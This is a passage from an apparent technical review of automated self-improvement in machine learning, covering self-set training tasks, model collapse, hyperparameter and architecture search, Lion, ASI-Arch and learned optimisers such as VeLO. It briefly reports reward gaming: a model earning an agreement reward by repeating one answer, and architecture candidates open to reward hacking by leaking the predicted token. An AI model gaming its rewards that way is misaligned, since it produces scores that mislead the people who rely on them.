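Without the filter, the model could earn the full agreement reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it was true. In Python, even rewarding the true output failed, because the training set filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run.

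Surprisingly, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers when the filter was on. A likely explanation is that the most common of 16 answers is right more often than a single answer, so voting improves on the unaided model, somewhat as search does in AlphaZero. But the vote was only useful while the Python filter kept bad tasks out. When Pu, Weng and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that the filter would have rejected, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training widened from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out tasks did not reveal the problem until about 40% were let through.

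A task-setting model can also keep producing one kind of question. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes maths questions and another answers them, and the most common answer is treated as correct. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that R-Zero's average maths score, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 49.1 in the third round to 42.9 in the fifth. With a penalty for questions that recycled earlier ones or tested the same skills, the score did not decline and reached 52.6 after five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports that forcing more variety improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results by an average of 4.4 points.

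Training on tasks a model sets itself can work almost as well as training on human ones where a program can verify the result. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter agent trained on its own tasks scored 59.67 on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, against 62.65 for training on human-annotated tasks. Self-set tasks are much harder to use for open-ended writing. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without a measure of success, the model setting the tasks has no signal for which are too easy or too hard, and tends to drift towards familiar, tidy problems and neglect things like subtle metaphors.

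### Model collapse

Repeated training on unfiltered output can make models worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on data generated by the one before, and the models gradually lost information about the original data. They called this model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) notes that Shumailov's group observed it in both language models and much simpler statistical models, and that later theoretical work proved it unavoidable when every round uses only synthetic data.

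When models train on text generated by earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and the model generates 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a new model that copies the frequencies in that sample would give it a probability of zero, and no later model could recover it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the extreme case, total collapse, as a model that always produces the same token. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk, in which random errors add up even though the average change in each round may be zero.

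*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) objects that these experiments discard the old data in each round, whereas real developers can keep it. When the real data stayed in the training set and synthetic data accumulated alongside it, collapse did not occur. To see why, suppose each round adds a batch of the same size, with an independent random error of variance 1. If each batch replaces the last, the variance of the total error grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, without limit. If the batches accumulate, the newest is only 1/n of the data in round n, so its error shifts the model by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² to the variance. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65.

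Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't necessarily make synthetic data useful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that the final model is still worse than one trained purely on real data. The two findings are compatible because *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses "collapse" to mean error that grows without limit, and a model can avoid that and still be worse. That paper counts at least four different uses of the term.

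AI systems can learn from their own output. AlphaZero started with random moves and trained only on its own games, each scored by its result. Model collapse is sometimes taken as proof that such learning is impossible, but in the collapse experiments, models train on their own output without a score. Adding real data helps them for much the same reason a score does, because both bring in information from outside the model.

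### The learning rule stays the same

The training procedure in these systems stayed fixed while the data changed. AlphaZero used the same loss formula for all 700,000 training steps, and DeepMind used the same settings and architecture for all three games. STaR used one filter throughout, and Absolute Zero used one reward formula. Self-rewarding models come closest to an exception because the grader changes as the model trains, but the grading instructions, the rule for pairing responses and the training algorithm stayed as Yuan and colleagues had written them.

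Under the broad definition used here, these loops can count as recursive self-improvement, since a stronger AlphaZero generates better games for its next round of training. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, would not count them. Their reason, much like Liu and colleagues', is that the procedure that produces the better versions stays fixed. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, make the same distinction about Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, whose play improved while its learning algorithm stayed fixed.

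Within the loop, gains come from added resources. More compute produces more games or more solved problems until the loop yields nothing new to learn. Luo and colleagues note that in robotics, data that robots collect by themselves often brings modest gains that level off or even reverse. Getting past such a point usually requires a change to the loop itself, such as STaR's hints or R-Diverse's penalty for repetition, and people made the change in both cases.

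## Automated search for settings, architectures and algorithms

In those cases people decided what to change, but a program can also search for changes. The simplest programs search over hyperparameters, and more complex ones search over architectures or whole training algorithms.

### Grid search and random search

Suppose a developer has to choose a learning rate, a number of layers and three other settings. Grid search picks a few values for each and trains a model with every combination. With four values for each of the five settings, that is 4⁵ = 1,024 training runs, and a sixth setting would raise the number to 4,096. Random search picks a random value for each setting from an allowed range for each run, and stops when the budget runs out.

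In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) found random search much more efficient than grid search, because usually only a few settings matter. If only the learning rate matters out of two settings, a three-by-three grid tests three learning rates in nine runs, while random search tests nine. Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven settings of small neural networks on eight image datasets, and random searches of eight trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100. The learning rate was important on every dataset, but the other important settings varied, so no single grid would have suited them all.

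The chance that random search succeeds is easy to calculate. If a fraction q of the search space counts as good, one trial misses it with probability 1 − q, and the chance that at least one of T trials hits it is:

1 − (1 − q)^T

Sixty random trials have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of the best 5% of settings. For the best 0.5%, the chance is only 26%, and raising it to 95% takes about 600 trials. These probabilities don't depend on the number of settings, but the quality of the best 5% depends on the ranges that the developer chose. When Bergstra and Bengio added options for preprocessing the images, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials instead of eight to beat the grid consistently. With 64 trials or more, it found better models than it had in the smaller space.

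Unlike random search, Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials. It fits a statistical model to them, predicts the scores of untried settings, and tries the one with the largest expected improvement. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) reports that this can tune models better than experts do. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* reports that it also outperformed random search on deep belief networks, an early type of deep network. The paper adds that several then-recent records in image classification had come from better configurations of existing techniques rather than from new ones.

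### Spending less on bad settings

Grid and random search normally train every model to the end, even those that are performing badly. Successive halving gives each setting a short run, discards the worst and trains the rest for longer. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that starts with 81 settings, measures training in passes through the data, and keeps the best third of the settings each time instead of half.

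| Round | Settings | Units of training for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search costs 405 units. Training all 81 settings for 81 units each would cost 6,561, about 16 times as much.

The saving depends on early results predicting later ones. A low learning rate, for example, often looks worse at first and better at the end, and an aggressive search would discard it in the first round. The Hyperband algorithm reduces this risk by running several versions of successive halving, from one that starts with 81 settings to one that trains a handful of settings in full. It was more than 20 times faster than random search on three image datasets, and more than ten times faster than Bayesian methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On a dataset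 of house numbers, however, a Bayesian method with its own rule for early stopping did better than Hyperband. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes a combination of the two approaches, in which Bayesian optimisation picks the settings and Hyperband determines how long to train them.

All these methods look for one set of values to use throughout training. Population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, lets the values change during the run. It trains many models in parallel with different settings. Periodically, it copies the parameters and settings of the best models over those of weaker ones, then randomly alters the copied settings. This produces both a trained model and a schedule of settings, such as a learning rate that falls during training. Li, Dalibard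 and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, used a more flexible version to train WaveNet, DeepMind's voice generator.

### Designing an architecture

An architecture search needs a search space, a way to propose candidates and a way to estimate their quality with less compute than full training. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small neural network, the controller, to generate descriptions of larger networks. For CIFAR-10, they searched over convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across an image. For each layer, the controller chose a filter height and a filter width, each from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and one of four filter counts. That gives 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, not counting the connections between layers, which the controller also chose.

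A program built each proposed network, trained it for 50 passes through the data and tested it on 5,000 held-out images. The accuracy determined a reward, R, which then adjusted the controller's own parameters, φ:

φ ← φ + η (R − b) ∇ log P_φ(architecture)

P_φ(architecture) is the probability that the controller assigns to that architecture. As in the self-training loops, high-scoring outputs become more likely. Subtracting b, a running average of past rewards, also makes architectures that score below average less likely.

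Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey, gives the duration as three to four weeks, which comes to roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days. The final network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for a comparable network designed by people, though another version of that human design reached 3.46%.

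The controller was responsible for only part of this. The network it found had an error of 4.47% after Zoph and Le tuned the learning rate and a few other settings with a small grid search. They then enlarged the same design themselves by adding 40 filters to every layer, which increased the number of parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and reduced the error to 3.65%.

Later searches looked for a cell, a small building block that a program repeats in a pattern fixed by people. This makes the space smaller, and a cell found in a small network can go into a big one. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution to find such cells. The search started with 100 random architectures, trained and scored. It then repeated these steps:

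1. Pick 25 architectures from the population at random and choose the most accurate as the parent.
2. Copy the parent and make one random change, such as swapping an operation or moving a connection.
3. Train the copy for 25 passes, score it and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest architecture.

Evolutionary algorithms more often remove the worst candidate, but Real and colleagues removed the oldest to keep the search from concentrating too early on a few good models. They ran the search on 450 graphics processors for about a week and trained 20,000 networks. The result, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-designed ones. An enlarged version set a record accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, a much harder test.

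### Searching in days instead of years

Most of that computing power went into training networks from scratch that were then discarded. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) avoids this by treating every candidate as part of one large network. When two candidates use the same operation in the same place, they share its parameters. The search can then test a new candidate with parameters already trained as part of earlier ones. This method, ENAS, took half a GPU-day.

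However, *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that an architecture can't perform at its best with shared parameters, which also have to serve many other architectures. The search may therefore rank candidates wrongly.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got rid of the separate candidates during the search. At each connection, their network applies every available operation at once and adds up the results. Operation i has a weight

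w_i = exp(α_i) / (exp(α_1) + … + exp(α_n))

With three operations and α values of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the α values can change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them. DARTS alternates between updating the α values to lower the loss on held-out images and updating the ordinary parameters to lower the loss on training images. This is the bilevel problem from the first section, with α as the outer variable. Solving it exactly would mean training the network to the end after each change in α, so DARTS approximates the result with a single training step. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest weights, discards the parameters and trains the resulting network from scratch.

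The table lists the compute each search used and the resulting error on CIFAR-10. NASNet-A came from a later project by Zoph, Le and others, in which a controller designed cells. AmoebaNet-B is related to AmoebaNet-A.

| Search | GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | about 17,000–22,000 | 3.65% |
| NASNet-A (controller, cells) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution, cells) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
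| ENAS (weight sharing) | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS (gradient descent) | 4 | 2.76% |
| Best of 24 random cells | 4 | 3.29% |

The comparison is rough because the processors were of different types, the first network is about ten times the size of most of the others, and all the later entries also used cutout, a training trick that blanks out part of each image. The compute figures for the faster methods are also incomplete. DARTS needed another GPU-day to choose among four runs and 1.5 GPU-days to train the winner. Even so, the compute needed for a competitive result fell about 500-fold from NASNet-A to DARTS, because of better search methods rather than more hardware.

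### The random-search baseline

The last row of the table shows that the best of 24 randomly drawn cells comes within about half a percentage point of DARTS. The sophisticated search methods may have contributed less than they seemed to.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this with stronger versions of random search. They first combined it with early stopping, much as in successive halving. This version evaluated more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days, whereas the original ENAS paper had compared its method with a single random architecture. They then tried random search with weight sharing, and also reran DARTS.

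| Method | GPU-days | Average test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing, first run | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with weight sharing, average of six runs | 9.7 each | 2.92% |

DARTS still did better, but early stopping alone closed about half of the gap between DARTS and the 24 random cells. The cell chosen with early stopping had an error of 2.85% in the best of its ten training runs, lower than the 2.89% published for ENAS.

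On Penn Treebank, a small language-modelling test, random search with weight sharing did slightly better than DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. But random search got 56.5 with different random seeds, a difference five times as large as the one between the two methods. Search had not clearly beaten human design on this test either. Li and Talwalkar list a hand-designed network at 54.4, although Liu, Simonyan and Yang give it 56.0. A standard older network with well-tuned hyperparameters reached 56.3, the same as the published result for ENAS, another search method.

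Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that introduced search methods at leading conferences since 2018. None supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Short training runs were also a poor guide to final performance. Of four architectures that DARTS found in separate runs, the one that looked best after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600.

If random search does almost as well as a sophisticated method, the search space probably explains much of the result. Liu, Simonyan and Yang drew this conclusion from their own random baseline. People had shaped their search space by choosing operations that already worked well in image networks, deciding how cells connect, and fixing the pattern in which they repeat. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, gives the rule of thumb that the best of k random architectures should be in the top 100/k%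 of the space. The best of 700 should therefore be in the top 0.14%, which will be very good in a space where most designs are decent.

Some evidence favors the search methods over random search. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same code and 20,000 networks per run, and random search came last. However, it had no early stopping, which Li and Talwalkar consider a serious handicap. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) responds to them using NASBench-101, a benchmark whose creators trained every architecture in the space beforehand, so the best possible result is known. After 2,000 trials, random search reached an average accuracy of 93.66%, compared with the best possible 94.18%. The paper calls this gap large. Closing it would eliminate about 8% of the remaining errors, which seems worthwhile, but that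 is also the most a better search could add in that space.

A better objection is that random search does badly where good candidates are rare. The 2023 survey cites several such results for large, diverse search spaces. If one candidate in 20 is good, 60 random trials give about a 95% chance of finding one. If one in a million is good, the same chance takes about three million trials, and a search that learns from near misses could need far fewer.

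The criticism still applies to narrower spaces. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes that random search often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes AgentNAS, a system that fills slots in a starting architecture. Evolution and random search each did better on three of six tasks. The paper infers from this that the space contains many strong candidates, and says its main results do not depend on using evolution.

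### Searching over whole algorithms

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search in which people put less of the answer into the search space. Each candidate is a complete learning program built from basic mathematical operations. The programs start out empty, and an evolutionary algorithm randomly adds, removes and changes instructions, keeping the programs that learn best on small tasks.

Almost every program in such a space is useless, so random search is unlikely to find a good one. Evolutionary search still found neural networks trained by gradient descent, although neither was provided as a building block. The first tasks used data labelled by other neural networks with random parameters, which probably helped, because a neural network is a natural solution to such tasks. The researchers later switched to distinguishing pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and let programs use more operations.

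The researchers also started evolution from an existing algorithm and varied the task. When the programs risked memorising the training data, they evolved something like dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When training had to be fast, they evolved a falling learning rate. People had invented all of these techniques years or decades earlier. The experiment is good evidence that a search can find such ideas with little human guidance, but it didn't give engineers a better way to train large models.

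Lion came closer to that. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over programs that turn gradients into parameter changes. They were looking for a replacement for optimisers such as Adam, and the search produced a very short rule:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − η (sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here g is the current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, and β₁ and β₂ control how quickly older gradients lose influence. The term λθ applies weight decay. The unusual part is sign(c), which is +1 or −1 and discards the size of the gradient.

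In the first section's example, gradient descent moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.47. With the same learning rate, Lion would move it to 0.49 (ignoring weight decay and past gradients), whether the gradient was 3 or 0.003. Lion moves every parameter by the same amount in a given step. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter and Lion keeps only one, so Lion stores 70 billion fewer numbers for a model with 70 billion parameters. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) lists lower memory use as one of Lion's main advantages.

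Chen and colleagues compared Lion with Adam and other standard optimisers. On image classification, Lion raised accuracy by up to 2% and reduced pretraining compute by up to a factor of five. For diffusion models, which generate images, it reduced compute by up to a factor of 2.3. On language models, it did about as well as Adam or somewhat better. Lion's gains were greater with larger batches, and in some settings they were small or not statistically significant. Google has also used Lion outside these experiments, in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

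*Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) relays one explanation for Lion's success, which is that taking the sign adds noise to the updates, and noise can discourage a network from memorising. People can investigate such questions because Lion is a three-line formula, which is much easier to analyse than a trained neural network that produces the updates.

*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, also values this readability, but asks whether a rule found on small models will work at full scale. A search tests so many candidates that it has to use small tasks. If gradients behave differently in a model a thousand times larger, the search has optimised for the wrong thing. The review therefore recommends careful tests across model sizes. Hand-written optimisers have the same problem, but a search can fit its small tasks more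 closely than a person would.

### Language models as designers

The evolutionary searches made random changes, most of which were useless or harmful. A language model can propose changes for a reason and write the code for them. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, a 2025 paper, describes ASI-Arch, which works this way. In each cycle, the Researcher module receives summaries of earlier architectures, explains the idea behind a new one and implements it. Proposals that fail a check go back to the Researcher with comments. Other modules train the designs, analyse the results and store them for later cycles. ASI-Arch first explores designs, then verifies the promising ones.

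*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes several difficulties in using language models to design architectures. Language models have relatively little knowledge of architecture design, because the literature is small and specialised. One mistake in a large codebase can silently corrupt training. The only way to measure an architecture's quality is to pretrain a model from scratch and run benchmarks, which is expensive and open to reward hacking, where a candidate gets a high score without being any better. For example, a layer that accidentally gave a model access to the token it was supposed to predict would achieve a very low loss but be useless.

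The novelty of the resulting architectures is disputed. The paper was originally titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) still cites it under that name. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, partly with moves that experts had not expected. The original title implied that ASI-Arch had done something similar for architectures, and the current one drops the comparison. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) cite recent analyses that found that language models' research ideas are narrow and mostly recombine existing ones, unlike people's ideas. They don't single out ASI-Arch, but the worry seems to apply because its Researcher works from past designs and human knowledge.

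The criticism that automated search only recombines known parts carries less weight when the results are useful. Lion combines two familiar ingredients, a running average of gradients and the sign operation, and was still useful. Zoph and Le noted that their best cell for language had many similarities to the LSTM, a human design from 1997. An architecture made of known parts can still be new as a whole, and developers care most about whether it trains better models.

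Li and Talwalkar's question is harder to dismiss, because a language model that proposes a thousand designs may find a good one by luck. Researchers can credit the model's judgement only after comparing its proposals with random variations of the same designs, using the same number of trials and the same total compute, and then retraining the best designs at a larger scale. Qu and Lu's experiment lacked a comparison at equal compute.

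### What a search can reach

A search can return a design that nobody had in mind, but only one built from the operations it is given. The DARTS space for images contains about 10⁹ versions of each of its two types of cell, and so about 10¹⁸ combinations, too many for a person to look through. All of them consist of convolutions, pooling (which summarises neighbouring values) and plain connections. In 2017, a year before DARTS, researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which is built around an operation called attention. The DARTS space didn't include attention, so the search could not have found a transformer even with far more compute.

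Adding operations to the list would make more designs possible but the good ones harder to find. When Zoph and Le also let their controller choose how far each filter moves between positions, the best network's error rose from 5.50% to 6.01%, even though the larger space contained every design in the smaller one. With enough trials, a search of the larger space must eventually do at least as well, as it did when Bergstra and Bengio allowed more preprocessing options. A developer with a fixed budget may still prefer the smaller space.

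How candidates are evaluated matters just as much. Liu, Simonyan and Yang ran the DARTS search over the same space, but adjusted the α values on the same images as the ordinary parameters instead of keeping separate images for the α values. The resulting cell had an error of 4.16%, worse than the best of 24 random cells, probably because the search had found an architecture good at memorising those images.

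Cao and Yang propose two conditions under which a system should add a new building block to its own search space. The block must shorten the solutions to a whole family of tasks by more than the length of its own definition, and it must let the system solve some tasks that it previously could not solve with the resources available. Programs can already extend their search spaces in a limited way. DreamCoder, for example, turns code fragments that recur in its solutions into reusable functions, though people still supply the tasks and the test of success.

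Cao and Yang think deciding what to keep is harder because a new building block may prove useful only in later tasks that the current evaluator doesn't include. Similarly, an architecture search might generate a design like the mixture of experts in Davidson's example, test it for 25 passes on a small network and discard it before its advantage at scale appeared.

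## Learning to learn by gradient descent

Chen and colleagues found Lion by testing complete update rules and keeping the best. If a rule contains numbers that can change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them instead, much as DARTS adjusts the weights on its candidate operations, to produce a learned optimiser. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to 1991, when Yoshua Bengio and others showed that a neural network's learning rule could have adjustable parameters of its own.

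### Training the update rule

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the hand-written rule with a small neural network, g:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + g(∇f(θ_t), h_t, φ)

Here f is the loss of the model being trained, θ_t are the model's parameters after t steps, and φ are the optimiser's parameters. The optimiser has a memory, h_t, which summarises earlier gradients. If g returned −η∇f(θ_t), this would be ordinary gradient descent.

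A network that handled all of a model's parameters together would be enormous. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore used a small network, an LSTM with two layers of 20 units, and applied it to each parameter separately. The network kept a separate memory for each parameter but used the same weights φ for all of them.

Training φ requires a measure of how good the optimiser is. The paper uses the sum of the model's losses along the training run, averaged over a collection of tasks:

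L(φ) = average over tasks of [f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_T)]

This is the meta-loss. Using only the last term would match the goal more closely, but the earlier steps would then provide no direct training signal.

A change in φ alters the first update and therefore θ₁, which alters the next loss and gradient, and so on to the end of the run. A program can record these calculations, a step known as unrolling, and work backwards through them with the chain rule to find the meta-gradient, which is the slope of the meta-loss for each number in φ. Andrychowicz and colleagues unrolled only 20 steps at a time, although most of their training runs had 100. They also left out the effect of φ on later gradients, which would have required second derivatives. They then used Adam, a hand-written optimiser, to update φ from the meta-gradient, with a learning rate chosen by random search.

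The learned optimiser beat Adam and three other standard optimisers, all with tuned learning rates, on random quadratic functions of ten variables. It also beat them at training a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to recognise handwritten digits. It still beat them when training lasted 200 steps instead of 100, and when the network had 40 units or a second hidden layer. Andrychowicz and colleagues then changed the network's activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. The optimiser had trained on networks that used the sigmoid, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. It no longer worked when they switched to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, although Adam works with both functions.

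The learned optimisers generalised better to other changes. An optimiser trained to restyle photographs as paintings, using one style and 64-by-64-pixel images, still worked well with a new style at twice the resolution. On CIFAR-10, an optimiser trained without the test classes did almost as well as one trained with them, though the team had to use one LSTM for the convolutional layers and another for the rest.

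Andrychowicz and colleagues deliberately looked for specialised rules. They cite a theorem that, in combinatorial optimisation, no algorithm beats random search when averaged over all possible problems. An optimiser can do better only by exploiting something its problems have in common. The learned optimiser failed on ReLU because it had exploited something the new network did not share.

### One learned number

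The simplest learned optimiser has a single parameter, the learning rate η. Suppose the training tasks are to minimise

f(x) = a·x²/2

with a equal to 1 or 3, starting from x = 1 and taking one step. The gradient is a·x, so the step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. The average loss afterwards is

L(η) = [(1 − η)² + 3(1 − 3η)²] / 4

and its slope, the meta-gradient, is 14η − 5. If η starts at 0.1, the meta-gradient is −3.6. With a meta-learning rate of 0.05, the next value of η is 0.1 + 0.05 × 3.6 = 0.28, then 0.334, then 0.350. It settles at 5/14, or about 0.357, where the slope is zero. This is a compromise, since the best learning rate would be 1 for the first task and 1/3 for the second. It still reduces the average loss from 1 to 0.107 in one step.

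On a new task with a = 6, each step multiplies x by 1 − 6 × 5/14, or about −1.14, so x jumps from one side of zero to the other and gets farther away each time. After ten steps it is 3.8 times as far from the minimum as when it started. The learned rate works only if a is below 5.6, and training on the two tasks would not have revealed this limit.

A more flexible optimiser could do better on these tasks by learning to subtract 1 from x whatever the gradient. Since every task starts at x = 1 and has its minimum at zero, this rule solves all of them in one step, including the new one. From x = 2, however, the same step would only reach x = 1. Giving the optimiser more parameters doesn't make it general, because it may learn a rule that relies on an accident of the training set, such as a shared starting point.

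In this example, a person chose the meta-learning rate. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to set that rate too, building a tower of optimisers in which each one tuned the settings of the one below. The user still had to choose the setting at the top, but that choice affected the results much less as the tower grew.

### Learning where to start

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps ordinary gradient descent and learns the parameters it starts from. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes the aim as good performance on a new task after a few gradient steps on a small amount of data. With one step per task, MAML chooses θ to minimise

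L₁(θ − η∇L₁(θ)) + L₂(θ − η∇L₂(θ)) + …

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses on different training tasks. Each task's gradient step starts from the same θ, and the sum measures the losses after those steps.

MAML can give a different answer from training one model on all the tasks. Suppose the first task has the loss x²/2, the second has the loss 3(x − 1)²/2, and the learning rate is 1/3. Ordinary training on both would give x = 3/4, which has the lowest average loss. But one gradient step solves the second task from any starting point, so MAML gives x = 0, the solution to the first. The average loss at x = 0 is 0.75, compared with 0.19 at x = 3/4, but one step on either task brings the loss on that task to zero.

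Researchers often test such methods by asking a model to recognise new kinds of object from a few labelled pictures. In Mini-ImageNet tests with five new classes, where guessing would score 20%, MAML scored 48.7% with one example per class and 63.1% with five, according to *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022).

### Learning without changing any parameters

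A network with fixed parameters can learn too, by using earlier parts of its input to process later parts. Imagine training one to predict coin flips. Each training sequence comes from a different coin, and the chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

A network can be trained to predict the flips of many coins, each with a probability of heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.75 after eight heads in ten flips. Gradient descent will push the network towards this formula because no other prediction has a lower average loss. The trained network can then estimate the bias of a new coin from its flips without changing its parameters, so ordinary training has given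 it a learning procedure.

The training tasks limit this procedure as well. If every training coin had a 40% or 60% chance of heads, the best prediction would never exceed 60%, even after a thousand heads in a row. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where training on a mixture of tasks gives a network a prior, or starting expectations, about new tasks.

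Language models do something similar with their prompts. Researchers call this in-context learning. Pretraining rewards a model for using the start of a document to predict the rest. In a list of English words and their French translations, for example, the first few lines make the later ones easier to predict. Developers can use this ability by putting worked examples in the prompt, as Zelikman and colleagues did with GPT-J. It isn't clear how much a model learns from such examples. They may mainly help it select among abilities it already has.

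In-context learning has an advantage over MAML because it doesn't require calculating gradients for each new task, but it isn't always as accurate. In Irie and colleagues' comparison, SNAIL, a transformer-like network that reads the labelled pictures as a sequence, scored 45.1% on Mini-ImageNet with one example per class and 55.2% with five, below MAML both times. A model also loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless someone stores the result.

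### Why learned optimisers are hard to train

Real training runs can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and unrolling all of them usually takes too much compute. Short unrolls, however, favour rules that do worse over long runs, a problem called truncation bias. In the one-number example, the best learning rate for a single step is 5/14. For a long run it is close to 1/2, which halves the distance to the minimum at every step on both tasks. After 20 steps, a rate of 5/14 leaves an average loss about 5,800 times higher than a rate of 1/2 does.

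Long unrolls cause a different problem. After T steps on f(x) = a·x²/2 from x = 1, the slope of the final loss with respect to the learning rate is

−a²T(1 − ηa)^(2T−1)

With η at 5/14 and T at 100, the slope is about 10¹⁵ for a = 6 and smaller than 10⁻³⁶ for a = 1. An average over both tasks would therefore contain no usable information about the second. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) identifies bias and exploding gradients as the main obstacles, and combines two ways of estimating the meta-gradient to avoid them. One is evolution strategies, which Luke Metz and his colleagues at Google made the basis of their later work. The program adds random noise ε to φ, runs the training, subtracts the same noise from φ and runs it again:

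∇L(φ) ≈ average of ε [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] / (2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This needs no chain rule, and averaging over the noise smooths out the sudden jumps in the meta-loss. But the estimates are noisy, so the program needs many training runs for each change to φ.

Training on the task set also takes a lot of compute, because each example is a whole machine-learning task. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) used about 6,000 tasks and 1,024 multi-core processors. To limit the compute needed, they allowed only tasks that took less than a tenth of a second per training step. Adding tasks improved the optimiser's results on tasks it had not trained on. Without tuning, it did about as well as hand-written optimisers whose settings had been modestly tuned. It was slightly worse at training a 35-layer image network on ImageNet,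 and it sometimes diverged on small CIFAR-10 networks that were unlike those in its training set.

### VeLO

VeLO is the largest attempt to overcome these obstacles with more compute. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained it for about four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. The training tasks included image networks, language models and other learned optimisers. For each block of parameters in the model being trained, an LSTM generates the weights of a tiny network, with four units per hidden layer, which computes the individual updates. The team minimised the loss at the end of each run and unrolled every run in full, which avoids truncation bias but takes a lot of compute.

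Researchers tested VeLO, a learned optimizer, on 83 small tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. On every task, VeLO reached a lower loss after 10,000 steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate. On about half of them, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks, although NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials per task and VeLO had one run. VeLO had learned to make larger updates early in training and smaller ones near the end, a schedule that people normally write by hand.

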